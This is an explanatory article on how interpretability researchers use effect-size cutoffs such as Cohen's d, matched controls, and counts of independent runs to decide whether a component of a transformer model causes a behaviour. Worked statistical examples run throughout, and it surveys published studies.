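# Effect-size thresholds for causal claims in interpretability research

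## How researchers test whether part of a model causes a behaviour

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work consists of small experiments in which a researcher changes the activity of one part of a network, observes how the output changes, and decides whether to call that part causal for some behaviour. Almost any change to a network shifts its output a little, so the researcher needs a way to decide how large a shift is enough. A common method is to call the part causal if the effect size reaches a set threshold. Effect size measures how large a difference is, rather than how sure anyone can be that the difference exists.

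Mistakes in these tests can matter outside the laboratory. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing urgency at the AI company Anthropic to deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Such a monitor could miss bad behaviour if it is built around a component that does not cause that behaviour.

### Transformers and how to intervene on them

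Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Inside the model, each position in the text has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer in turn updates these numbers by adding to them. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position separately. Because every head adds its output to the same stream, later layers can use the output of earlier ones. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyse, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in total.

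Researchers intervene on whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, directions in activation space, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that represents a model's activity with a few active units). They do this in three main ways.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its output to zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this can push the model into states that never occur in normal operation, so some researchers instead substitute the component's average output or its output on another input.

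Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. For example, a researcher runs a model on a question about Paris and again on the same question about Rome, puts one attention head's activity from the Rome run into the Paris run, and checks whether the answer moves from France towards Italy.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activity to push its output one way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to test whether a direction learned from true and false statements influences what a model outputs. A single fixed strength gave effects of very different sizes, so the experimenters calibrated the strength separately for each combination of model, dataset, layer and method of finding the direction. The effect size in a steering experiment therefore depends partly on the strength the experimenter chose.

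The same subtraction serves for all of these. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define a component's effect as the difference in some metric *m* with and without the intervention:

$$\text{effect} = m(x) - m(x;\ do(z = z'))$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* is the component's natural activity on that prompt, and *do* means that the experimenter overwrites *z* with another value, *z′*. Mueller and colleagues warn that experimenters will find different components influential depending on whether *z′* is zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

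### One test from start to finish

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a simple test of copying in GPT-2 small. Each prompt contains four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the model should produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts, used half to choose attention heads, and held out the other half to measure the chosen heads' effects.

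Huang measured log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right word, because accuracy can miss the effect of removing a head. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's top choice is right, so it stays the same if the model becomes much less confident but its top choice doesn't change. GPT-2 small's accuracy is 99.5% here and 0% on the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison, where it cannot fall at all. Log-probability is measured in nats and is 0 when the model is certain of the right word and negative otherwise. The untouched model averaged −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44.

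A third popular metric is the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's score minus a particular wrong answer's. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used it on sentences with two names, where the model must pick which name comes next. Ablating fifteen sparse autoencoder features together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, which cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 41 to 1 to about 28 to 1. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%, so the same intervention seems to have a modest effect or almost none, depending on the metric.

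Huang then intervened by zeroing each of the 144 heads, one at a time. A layer computes its heads' outputs separately, then mixes them and adds the result to the residual stream, so removing one head requires zeroing its output before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice after the mixing, which removes part of many heads' outputs at once. The effects from that code had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common.

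With the correct method, Huang subtracted the right word's log-probability after ablation from its log-probability before. The five heads with the largest drops on the first half of the prompts had an average drop of 0.412 nats on the held-out half when each was removed on its own. A drop of that size cuts the probability of the right word by about a third.

Researchers average over several runs, where each run is one measurement that counts as a data point. Huang's test varies the prompt between runs, using 100 held-out prompts on one trained model. A researcher could instead vary the trained model, which can reveal differences that no number of prompts on a single copy would show. In *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence*, Tran examined five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random seeds and found one pattern in four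 of them and an opposing pattern in the fifth.

The last step is to apply a rule of the general form "call the component causal if the effect size is at least *c* over *n* runs", where *c* is the cutoff. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how instructions placed before a conversation alter a model's computation, a model passed the causal test if patching the layers that the instructions seemed to affect changed the output by over 0.01 more than patching the other layers did. Sixteen of 17 models passed. In the three largest, patching the seemingly affected layers changed the output by over 0.42, compared with under 0.03 for the other layers, so the exact cutoff hardly mattered, but such a wide gap may not occur in other experiments. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) used a cutoff of −5% for its head ablations, acknowledged that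 this might seem arbitrary, and tried other values, which is an easy and useful check. On one small Llama model, any cutoff between −20% and 0 separated the selected heads from random ones.

Both cutoffs are in the units of the study's own metric, which seems to be the more common practice in published intervention studies. Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, has no units, so in principle one cutoff, such as 0.8, could apply to both log-probabilities and logit differences. How such a rule works in practice depends on the standard deviation and the number of runs.

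### The statistics, on five runs

Suppose a researcher ablates one head on five prompts, and the log-probability of the right answer drops by 0.9, −0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 nats. The negative number means the model did slightly better without the head on the second prompt. The mean drop is 0.4 nats.

The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean. The squared distances of the runs from the mean add up to 0.64. Dividing that by one less than the number of runs gives 0.16, and the square root of 0.16 is the standard deviation, 0.4 nats.

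The standard error describes how much the mean would typically vary if the researcher repeated the five-run experiment many times. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.4/√5, or about 0.18. More runs make the standard error smaller, whereas the standard deviation settles near the true spread between runs.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured mean when there are many runs, but 2.78 when there are five, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval here therefore runs from −0.10 to 0.90 nats.

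The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the head's true average effect were zero. Here it is 0.09, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. It is not the probability that the head does nothing, although people often read it that way. (Both calculations assume that the runs are independent of one another and that their effects roughly follow a bell curve.)

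Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If this head's true average drop and standard deviation were both 0.4 nats, an experiment with five runs would reach p < 0.05 only about 40% of the time.

The mean divided by the standard deviation is 1.0, which is above the 0.8 cutoff, so the effect is labelled "causal" even though the confidence interval includes zero. The arithmetic is correct, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the size of the effect in this sample without accounting for how precisely five runs can estimate it.

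Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, observes that researchers usually summarise intervention experiments with a point estimate and no interval, which makes it hard to tell a stable effect from chance variation in the sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on such unstable estimates can produce unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Huang did report an interval for the drop of 0.412 nats (0.353 to 0.474), so the effect of those five heads is clearly not zero on prompts of that kind.

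### Four claims behind the word "causal"

Even when researchers measure an effect well, it is still unclear what they can claim about the component, because "causal" can refer to at least four claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest standard for a causal claim is that the intervention changes the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), on why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, treats a component as causally involved if replacing its activity changes the behaviour. That principle is correct, but it supports only limited conclusions. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model refusing a harmful request. If overwriting the activity at some layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is the refusal mechanism or that the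 result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

A stronger claim is that the intervention changes the output more than comparable interventions do. Damaging any part of a network tends to hurt its performance, so researchers need a matched control, which applies the same intervention to similar components they did not select. Huang compared the five chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five, whose average drop was 0.029 nats, and with 1,000 sets from the same layers, whose average was 0.051. No set of either kind reached 0.412. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) ablated sparse autoencoder features that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences and, for comparison, an equal number of randomly chosen features.

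A stronger claim is that the component matters for this task and not for others. The evidence for this is much weaker for Huang's heads. Huang subtracted the drop on arithmetic from the drop on copying, which left 0.139 nats for the chosen heads against 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 prompts per task, the figure fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads did pass the same test (p = 0.001). An effect can therefore be real, and far larger than that of random heads, even when the evidence that it is specific to the task is weak. The name features in *From Correlation to Cause* are a clearer example of specificity. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its preferred name was the right answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts.

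The strongest claim is that the component carries out a specific computation, such as adding or selecting the operation that the prompt asks for. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested claims like this in Qwen2.5-7B, a model about sixty times the size of GPT-2 small. Ablating five selected heads worsened performance by 1.875 nats on questions about adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activity while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Most people would conclude from these results that the head handles time arithmetic.

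Quirke then moved the head's activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model's answer should have shifted towards the sum. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats. But the corresponding rise was 1.338 nats in a control where the transplanted activity came from a prompt with the same operation as the target, so the transplant did not carry over addition specifically. Quirke ran the full version of this test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no head that cleanly transferred a computation, though other components, or heads in the untested combinations, might still do so.

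## Cohen's d and where its cutoffs come from

Researchers can choose among several standard deviations when they calculate Cohen's d, and the same experiment can give a small d or an enormous one depending on the choice. The original formula is for two separate groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who did not:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = w\,s_1^2 + (1 - w)\,s_2^2, \qquad w = \frac{n_1 - 1}{n_1 + n_2 - 2}$$

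*M* is a group's mean, *s* its standard deviation and *n* its size. The denominator *s*ₚ, the pooled standard deviation, combines the spread within the two groups, and the weight *w* makes the larger group count for more. If *d* is 0.5, the two means are half a pooled standard deviation apart.

Interpretability experiments rarely have two separate groups. A researcher usually runs the same prompts twice, once with the component intact and once with it ablated, so each prompt can serve as its own comparison. The paired version of d divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

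$$d_{\text{paired}} = \frac{M_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{diff}}}$$

If the scores have the same standard deviation in both conditions, the paired version equals the pooled version divided by √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between a prompt's two scores. The paired d is therefore larger whenever *r* is above 0.5. In ablation experiments *r* will often be far above 0.5, because a prompt that was hard for the intact model usually stays hard after one head is removed.

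The statistician Gene Glass proposed another version in 1976 that divides by the standard deviation of the control group alone. He was thinking of studies that compare several treatments with one control. With a pooled denominator, two treatments with the same average result can get different effect sizes because one made the results more scattered. In interpretability, the control is the untouched model. Dividing every head's drop by the untouched model's standard deviation keeps the heads in the same order as their raw drops, which the other versions do not guarantee.

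### One drop, three values of d

Suppose that the log-probabilities behind the earlier five-prompt example, in nats, were as follows:

| Prompt | Head intact | Head ablated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | −2.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −3.3 | −3.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.9 | −2.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | −1.8 | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

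The spread across prompts is 0.98 nats with or without the head, so the pooled formula and Glass's formula both give 0.4/0.98, or 0.41. The paired formula gives 0.4/0.4, or 1.0.

Suppose the researcher has five copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, and records each copy's average score over several hundred prompts. These averages will probably vary much less than scores on single prompts do, because hard and easy prompts balance out within each copy. If the standard deviation across the intact copies is 0.1 nats and the average drop is again 0.4 nats, d is 4.0.

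The head fails a cutoff of 0.8 when d is 0.41 and passes when d is 1.0 or 4.0, although a drop of 0.4 nats always cuts the right answer's probability by about a third.

Dividing by the spread across prompts compares the drop with how much the prompts differ in difficulty. If the researcher replaced a varied set of prompts with near-copies of one sentence, this d would probably rise, even if removing the head caused the same drop. The paired d mostly measures how consistent the effect is. If removing a head lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.010 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the paired d is 2.0, although the right answer has lost only 1% of its probability. Dividing by the spread across seeds compares the drop with the variation that retraining produces anyway, which suits a claim about a kind of model better than a claim about one trained copy.

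Psychologists have a more natural denominator. They usually want to know about a population of people, and the spread among the people in the study estimates the spread in that population. People also give slightly different answers when tested twice. A model that runs twice on the same prompt gives the same log-probability, apart from rounding, so nearly all the spread comes from whatever the researcher decided to vary. (Rounding can matter for tiny effects. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) repeated its first study in a more precise number format because the original format was too coarse to measure single neurons.)

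*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that a component's causal score, even when calculated exactly, varies strongly from one input to the next. Huang's copying heads seem to have been fairly consistent by comparison. If the interval around the drop of 0.412 nats reflects variation across the 100 held-out prompts, the standard deviation of the drops was about 0.31 and the paired d about 1.3. Huang reported the drop in nats, which are easier to interpret than d.

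### The correction for small samples

With few runs, d is too large on average. The standard deviation of a small sample is sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and because it is the denominator, the low values inflate d by more than the high values shrink it. The statistician Larry Hedges worked out a correction in 1981, which is to multiply d by approximately

$$1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}$$

Here *df*, the degrees of freedom, is the number of runs minus one for paired data and the total number of runs minus two for two separate groups.

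For five paired runs the factor is 1 − 3/15, or 0.80, which reduces the example's d of 1.0 to 0.80, the cutoff itself. (The exact factor is 0.798, which puts d just below the cutoff.) Whether this head counts as causal therefore depends on a correction that many researchers leave out. With three runs the factor is 0.57, so an uncorrected d has to reach 1.4 for the corrected value to be 0.8. With 100 runs the factor is 0.99 and makes little difference. The correction removes only the average overestimate, so a single d from five runs can still be far from the true value in either direction.

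### Where 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 come from

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed d = 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as a medium one and 0.8 as a large one in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1969; second edition 1988). The book explains how to choose a sample size before running an experiment, which requires guessing how large the effect will be. Researchers often had no idea, so Cohen gave them three values to use. To have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, a comparison of two groups needs about 390 people per group if d is 0.2, 64 if it is 0.5 and 26 if it is 0.8. Cohen illustrated a small effect with the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and a large one with the difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls.

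The 0.8 cutoff began as a planning assumption about effects that nobody had measured yet. A rule that calls a component causal when d reaches 0.8 instead applies the cutoff to an effect that has already been measured. Cohen's calculations give no reason to think that a cause must have an effect that large, and a real cause can have a d of 0.1.

Cohen also warned against relying on the labels. Cohen wrote that their meaning depends on the area of research and even on the content and method of the particular study, and that offering defaults for a field as diverse as behavioural science carried some risk. Cohen accepted that risk to provide a common frame of reference, but recommended the values "only when no better basis for estimating the ES [effect size] index is available".

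The statistician Russell Lenth later objected that a researcher who plans for a "medium" effect will choose the same sample size whether the measuring instrument is accurate or poor. A report for the US Department of Education recommended comparing an effect with those found in comparable studies instead of using Cohen's labels.

Interpretability doesn't yet have a useful set of d values for comparison. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied how typing errors and similar noise disturb a model's layers. In the deep layers of Phi-3.5, the disturbance differed between prompts the model then got wrong and prompts it still got right, with a d of about 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.9 when the noise consisted of homophones. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ablated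 parts of a model trained on gene activity, and most of the d values were indistinguishable from zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applied Cohen's labels to features that respond more to reasoning text than to other text, and called average values of 0.675 to 1.043 medium to large.

The sparse autoencoder features in *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* had far higher values, with an average d of 5.11 in GPT-2 small and 7.22 in Gemma 2 9B for distinguishing their own category of text from other text. Even an extended version of Cohen's scale stops at 2.0, for "huge". Yet ablating such features changed the output on mathematics problems in only 4 of 12 conditions for GPT-2 small and 2 of 12 for Gemma. Of these four studies, only the one on gene activity used d to measure the effect of an intervention. The others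 used it to compare activity on two sets of texts, and knowing what value is normal for one kind of comparison gives little guidance about what is normal for the other.

In 1999 a task force of the American Psychological Association recommended reporting raw differences rather than d when the units mean something in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day. Nats meet this condition because they convert directly into a change in probability. Standardising makes more sense when a study combines metrics that share no unit, or when the scale is arbitrary.

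### Whether small effects matter

Psychologists still argue about the labels, mostly over whether they lead researchers to dismiss effects that matter. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (2019) proposed more generous labels, calling a d of about 0.63 large and 0.87 very large. They argued, as did Friedrich Götz and colleagues (2021), that small effects are normal in psychology and can become important outside the laboratory. A small effect may accumulate through repeated exposure, or it may matter because it reaches many people. Media campaigns against smoking, for example, have small effects by Cohen's standards but lead many people to quit.

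Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, agree that arbitrary labels are a bad reason to dismiss an effect, but they worry that psychologists are starting to accept every effect as important. Of the 48 papers that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered any reason why the effect might not matter. Effects can grow outside a study, but they can also shrink, for example when people get used to a stimulus or resist attempts to influence them. When researchers tried evidence-based marriage programmes at eight US sites, one site had positive effects, six had none and one had negative effects. The programmes came from research on middle-class couples, but the sites served poorer ones. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who says that an effect matters, or that it doesn't, to name both the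 mechanisms that would amplify it and those that would counteract it, so that others can check the claim.

This seems a better standard for interpretability than any fixed label, partly because researchers can test such mechanisms more easily in a model than in a society. A small change to each token might compound over a long answer. Labiosa and colleagues found signs of this when they trained small add-ons called adapters in different layers of four models. Adapters in the layers their diagnostics flagged did the most damage on mathematics problems that the models solved with long written reasoning, and much less on multiple-choice questions. Models also have counteracting mechanisms. When a researcher ablates one head, other heads may compensate, making the measured effect smaller than the head's normal contribution.

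### How averaging changes an effect size

Paul Bogdan, a psychologist and neuroscientist who also works on interpretability, argues that an effect size means little without the details of the study that produced it. Bogdan's example is an imaginary experiment on whether larger school lunches improve exam results at 40 schools with 100 students each. The researchers randomly assign each school to give all its students a normal lunch, 100 extra calories or 200 extra calories.

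If the researchers correlate calories with exam scores across all 4,000 students, they might find a correlation of 0.05. If they first average the scores within each school and use the 40 averages, they might find 0.20, even though the lunches' effect on students is the same. The correlation rises because students' scores differ for many reasons unrelated to lunch, and averaging removes much of that variation. In this example, the school averages would have a quarter of the spread of the individual scores, so the correlation is four times as large. Converted to d, the effect goes from about 0.10 to about 0.41, or from below Cohen's "small" to nearly "medium".

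The researchers could also raise the correlation by adding questions to the exam, which makes it more reliable, or by serving 150 and 300 extra calories instead of 100 and 200. Interpretability researchers can do the same by pooling a feature's activity over a whole response instead of reading it at one token, or by steering more strongly.

Averaging over prompts can raise an attention head's d above a cutoff even though the head's effect is unchanged. Suppose that ablating the head lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.4 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between prompts. The paired d is 0.4. If the researcher divides 125 independent prompts into five batches of 25 and counts each batch average as one run, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 and d rises to about 2. Both values are correct, but a cutoff of "d of at least 0.8 over five runs" is much easier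 to meet when each run is a batch average than when it is a single prompt.

Bogdan does not offer a rule to replace the labels, and concedes that it is hard to draw a clear lesson beyond building intuition about one's data. But a researcher who judges each effect in context has a lot of freedom to choose a context that makes the effect look impressive. The best argument for a fixed cutoff is that it removes some of this freedom.

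### Rules in use

Some interpretability researchers state explicit cutoffs, but the field has no standard rule, and rules that pair a cutoff in Cohen's d with a minimum number of runs appear to be rare. Labiosa and colleagues, for example, report d but do not use it to decide what is causal. They do set a cutoff for checking whether activation patching works on a given model at all. They replace the activity in every layer with activity from a clean version of the prompt, and if this repairs less than 80% of the model's errors, they treat the results for that model as exploratory.

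The website Mechanistic Validity, which sets out formal criteria for claims about a model's mechanisms, comes closest to pairing a cutoff with a minimum number of runs. Its *Internal Validity* counts a component as necessary if ablating it removes more than 10% of the model's performance on the task, while ablating a random set of the same size removes less than 5%. The examples in *How to Write a Verdict Statement* set a minimum of 100 data points and three seeds. Under *Criterion E4*, a component must account for at least 10% of the logit difference to be part of the main mechanism, and counts as a minor contributor below 5%. A component that passes is labeled "causally suggestive", which *Verdict Tier 2* places second on a scale of five.

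These percentages are more meaningful than d, but they also depend on the experimenter's choices. One group of heads in GPT-2 small scores about 0.87, which Mechanistic Validity calls strong, when researchers replace its output with an average. The same group scores below 0.50, which is moderate at best, when they use output from other prompts. The cutoffs also seem hard to apply consistently. In Mechanistic Validity's sample verdict for a "causally suggestive" circuit, the random set scores 0.12, apparently well above the limit of 0.05.

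Other cutoffs are much lower. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discarded sparse autoencoder features whose steering changed the model's output probabilities by less than 0.01 in total, on a scale from 0 to 2. This cutoff is reasonable for removing features that do almost nothing, but passing it is weak evidence that a feature plays an important role.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) set no minimum size in its main criterion. In all three random seeds, an effect had to exceed the effects of two kinds of control direction by a margin whose interval excluded zero. One result, in the small model Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion with an effect of 0.00047. A later check showed that the experimenters had changed the model's activity about three times as much along the tested direction as along one kind of control, and about twelve times as much as along the other. They concluded that the result had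 passed but did not support a clean causal interpretation.

| Source | Effect measure | Cutoff | Number of runs | What varied between runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The System Prompt Illusion* | Change in the share of output lines that look like code | More than 0.01 above the change from patching control layers | 10 per model | Prompt | "Passes the causal test" |
| *Look Before You Steer* | Total change in output probabilities | 0.01 | One held-out set | Prompt | Feature kept or discarded |
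| Huang | Drop in log-probability | Above matched control heads | 100 | Prompt | Supports a "causal interpretation" |
| *What Would Falsify It?* | Effect of a direction beyond that of control directions | Interval excludes zero in every seed | 3 | Random seed | Criterion "passes" |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Share of errors repaired by patching all layers | 80% | 50 to 100 | Prompt | "Confirmed" or "exploratory" |
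| Mechanistic Validity | Share of performance lost | Above 10%, with a random set below 5% | At least 100, with 3 seeds | Prompt and seed | "Causally suggestive" |

A rule that compares a component with controls also depends on which controls the researcher picks. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating four candidate heads lowered accuracy on unfamiliar inputs from 0.221 to 0.129. Ablating four control heads raised it to 0.340, while ablating a random set from the same layer lowered it to 0.204. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), which scores attention heads as helping a task, interfering with it or being irrelevant, repeated its fitting procedure with ten random seeds for each model and dataset.

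A cutoff restrains researchers only if they fix it before they see the results. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) recorded six predictions for each model, each with a numeric pass mark, in a time-stamped code repository before using the held-out data. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* originally required a set of neurons to produce an effect of at least half the model's normal margin between answers, and none of the 4,096 sets did. The researchers then switched to a cutoff relative to the effect of the whole group of neurons, but did so before collecting more data and still reported the original failure.

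*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) is another case in which a check planned in advance gave an unwelcome result. It measured the ratio of all features in a sparse autoencoder to those that counted as causal. The experimenters had committed to checking whether this ratio stayed below 10 for at least four of five cutoffs, and it did for three. The highest cutoff was 100 times the lowest, and the ratio ranged from 3.1 to 21.4 across the five, so the choice of cutoff could change the result about sevenfold.

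In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses using thresholds set in advance, and used power calculations to recommend sample sizes. Bugaud studied small recurrent networks, which take little compute to train, and could therefore test predictions on 300 newly trained models. Most researchers who study large language models have only one trained copy of each, so their runs usually use different prompts on the same model.

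## What counts as a separate run

A result with "n = 5" could come from five tokens in one answer, five prompts, five answers to the same prompt, or five models trained from scratch. Repeating an experiment shows only the variation caused by what the researcher changed between repeats, so the number means little unless the reader knows what changed.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends finding the level at which the conditions of the experiment are "independently re-rolled" and counting at that level. Interpretability researchers repeat at least six different things:

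| What varies between runs | What the runs support a claim about | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Token within one response | That response | Other responses, even to the same prompt |
| Sampling seed, which decides the words the model happens to pick | The model's responses to that prompt | Other prompts |
| Prompt | Prompts of that kind, on this trained model | Other kinds of prompt and other models |
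| Seed of an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder | What that training method finds in this model | Other models |
| Seed that picks the control components | The typical effect of damaging unselected components | Whether the selected component's effect holds elsewhere |
| Seed of the model itself | Models with this design and training data | Other designs, sizes and training data |

Rows lower in the table are not always better. A company that wants to monitor one deployed model needs prompts that resemble real use, but it doesn't need retrained copies, because that model is the whole population of interest.

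### What different seeds can show

Changing the random seed produces a separate run only if the seed affects the experiment. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected influential attention heads under four settings, with five seeds for each. In each of the three deterministic settings, all five seeds produced the same selection, presumably because there was nothing random for the seed to change, so they count as one run. In the fourth setting, which involved randomness, the selections differed. Lists are published for three of its seeds, and any two of those lists shared between 56% and 86% of the heads that appeared on at least one of them.

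The random seed used to pick controls can change their results a great deal, so a single control set can be badly misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* originally ablated one random set of heads per model as a control. In the open research model Pythia 1B, this raised the test score from 4.05% to 36.05%. Scores for eight further random sets averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, so the original set was more extreme than any of them.

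An effect measured with a sparse autoencoder depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. Only 30% of the 131,000 features appeared under different seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. The two studies used different models and numbers of features, so it is hard to say why their figures differ so much.

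Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the features that rarely reappear had little effect on the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many. A feature with a large ablation effect is therefore probably more likely than average to reappear with a different seed. Researchers can check this directly by training a second autoencoder, which takes far less compute than training a second language model.

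Retraining the model takes the most compute of any kind of separate run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of most of their designs, which had up to eight layers, and five copies of GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of these best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In deeper layers, the heads with poor matches also tended to be more important within their layer. Generalising from one trained copy therefore seems especially risky for claims about middle and deep layers.

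Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability researchers usually want to make general claims, but have no clear idea of what a representative sample of models would be. Trott looked at heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes. These heads formed at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 5 in layer 3 attends to the previous token" can only be a claim about one trained copy. "Models of this kind develop a head that attends to the previous token" can be a claim about all of them. (Both Trott and Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns, and heads with similar patterns might still have different effects when ablated.)

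If a study trains only a few models, its confidence intervals should reflect that. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) trained three models from different seeds and based its intervals across seeds on those three, no matter how many times it resampled the data within each model. A 95% interval from three runs is wide, extending 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean, because three models give little information about the next one.

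### When every run gives the same number

Suppose a researcher ablates a head five times on the same prompt, and the log-probability of the right answer falls by 0.4 nats every time. The standard deviation is zero, so Cohen's d is 0.4/0, which is undefined.

Repeated runs of the same computation can differ slightly because computers sometimes add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If this produces a standard deviation of 0.000001 nats, an effect of 0.4 nats has a d of 400,000. A head whose ablation raises the loss by only 0.00001 nats would have a d of 10 and pass any cutoff in use, although the head does essentially nothing. The rule "d of at least 0.8 over five runs" doesn't exclude either case unless it also specifies what must vary between runs.

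Published studies contain statistics almost this extreme. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged a model to imitate how people with aphasia, a language disorder, name pictures. It compared the results from 50 random seeds with a baseline and reported a t-statistic of 595, where t is the mean difference divided by its standard error. Dividing by the square root of 50 converts this to a d of about 84. This d is so large because the results hardly varied between seeds, with the seed explaining only about 0.1% of the variation in outcomes. The small spread is good evidence that the choice of seed doesn't matter, but it makes d a very poor measure of how large the effect is.

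When reruns give identical results, a single run measures the effect on that prompt exactly, so a claim about only that prompt and model doesn't need statistics. A claim that extends to untested prompts or models is uncertain, and rerunning the same prompt can't reduce that uncertainty.

Sampling a model's answers at random creates variation, but not always a useful kind. When the answer is a single token, the model already outputs its probability, so sampling 1,000 answers only roughly estimates a number the researcher could have read directly. Sampling makes more sense for long answers, because researchers can't directly calculate how likely a model is to write, say, a harmful essay.

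### Related runs count for less

Most datasets fall between identical reruns and independent runs. Prompts from the same template resemble one another, as do tokens from the same response. Counting such observations as independent is a mistake that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called "pseudoreplication".

The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would estimate the mean equally well:

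$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number in each group, and *r* is the correlation between two runs from the same group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the denominator to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one neighbourhood.

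Suppose a researcher writes five sentence templates and fills each with 200 different sets of names. The 1,000 prompts are worth the following number of independent ones:

| Correlation within a template (*r*) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 334 |
| 0.05 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template gives 1,000 prompts from five templates an effective sample size of only 48. Adding more names barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 50. Writing five more templates would roughly double it.

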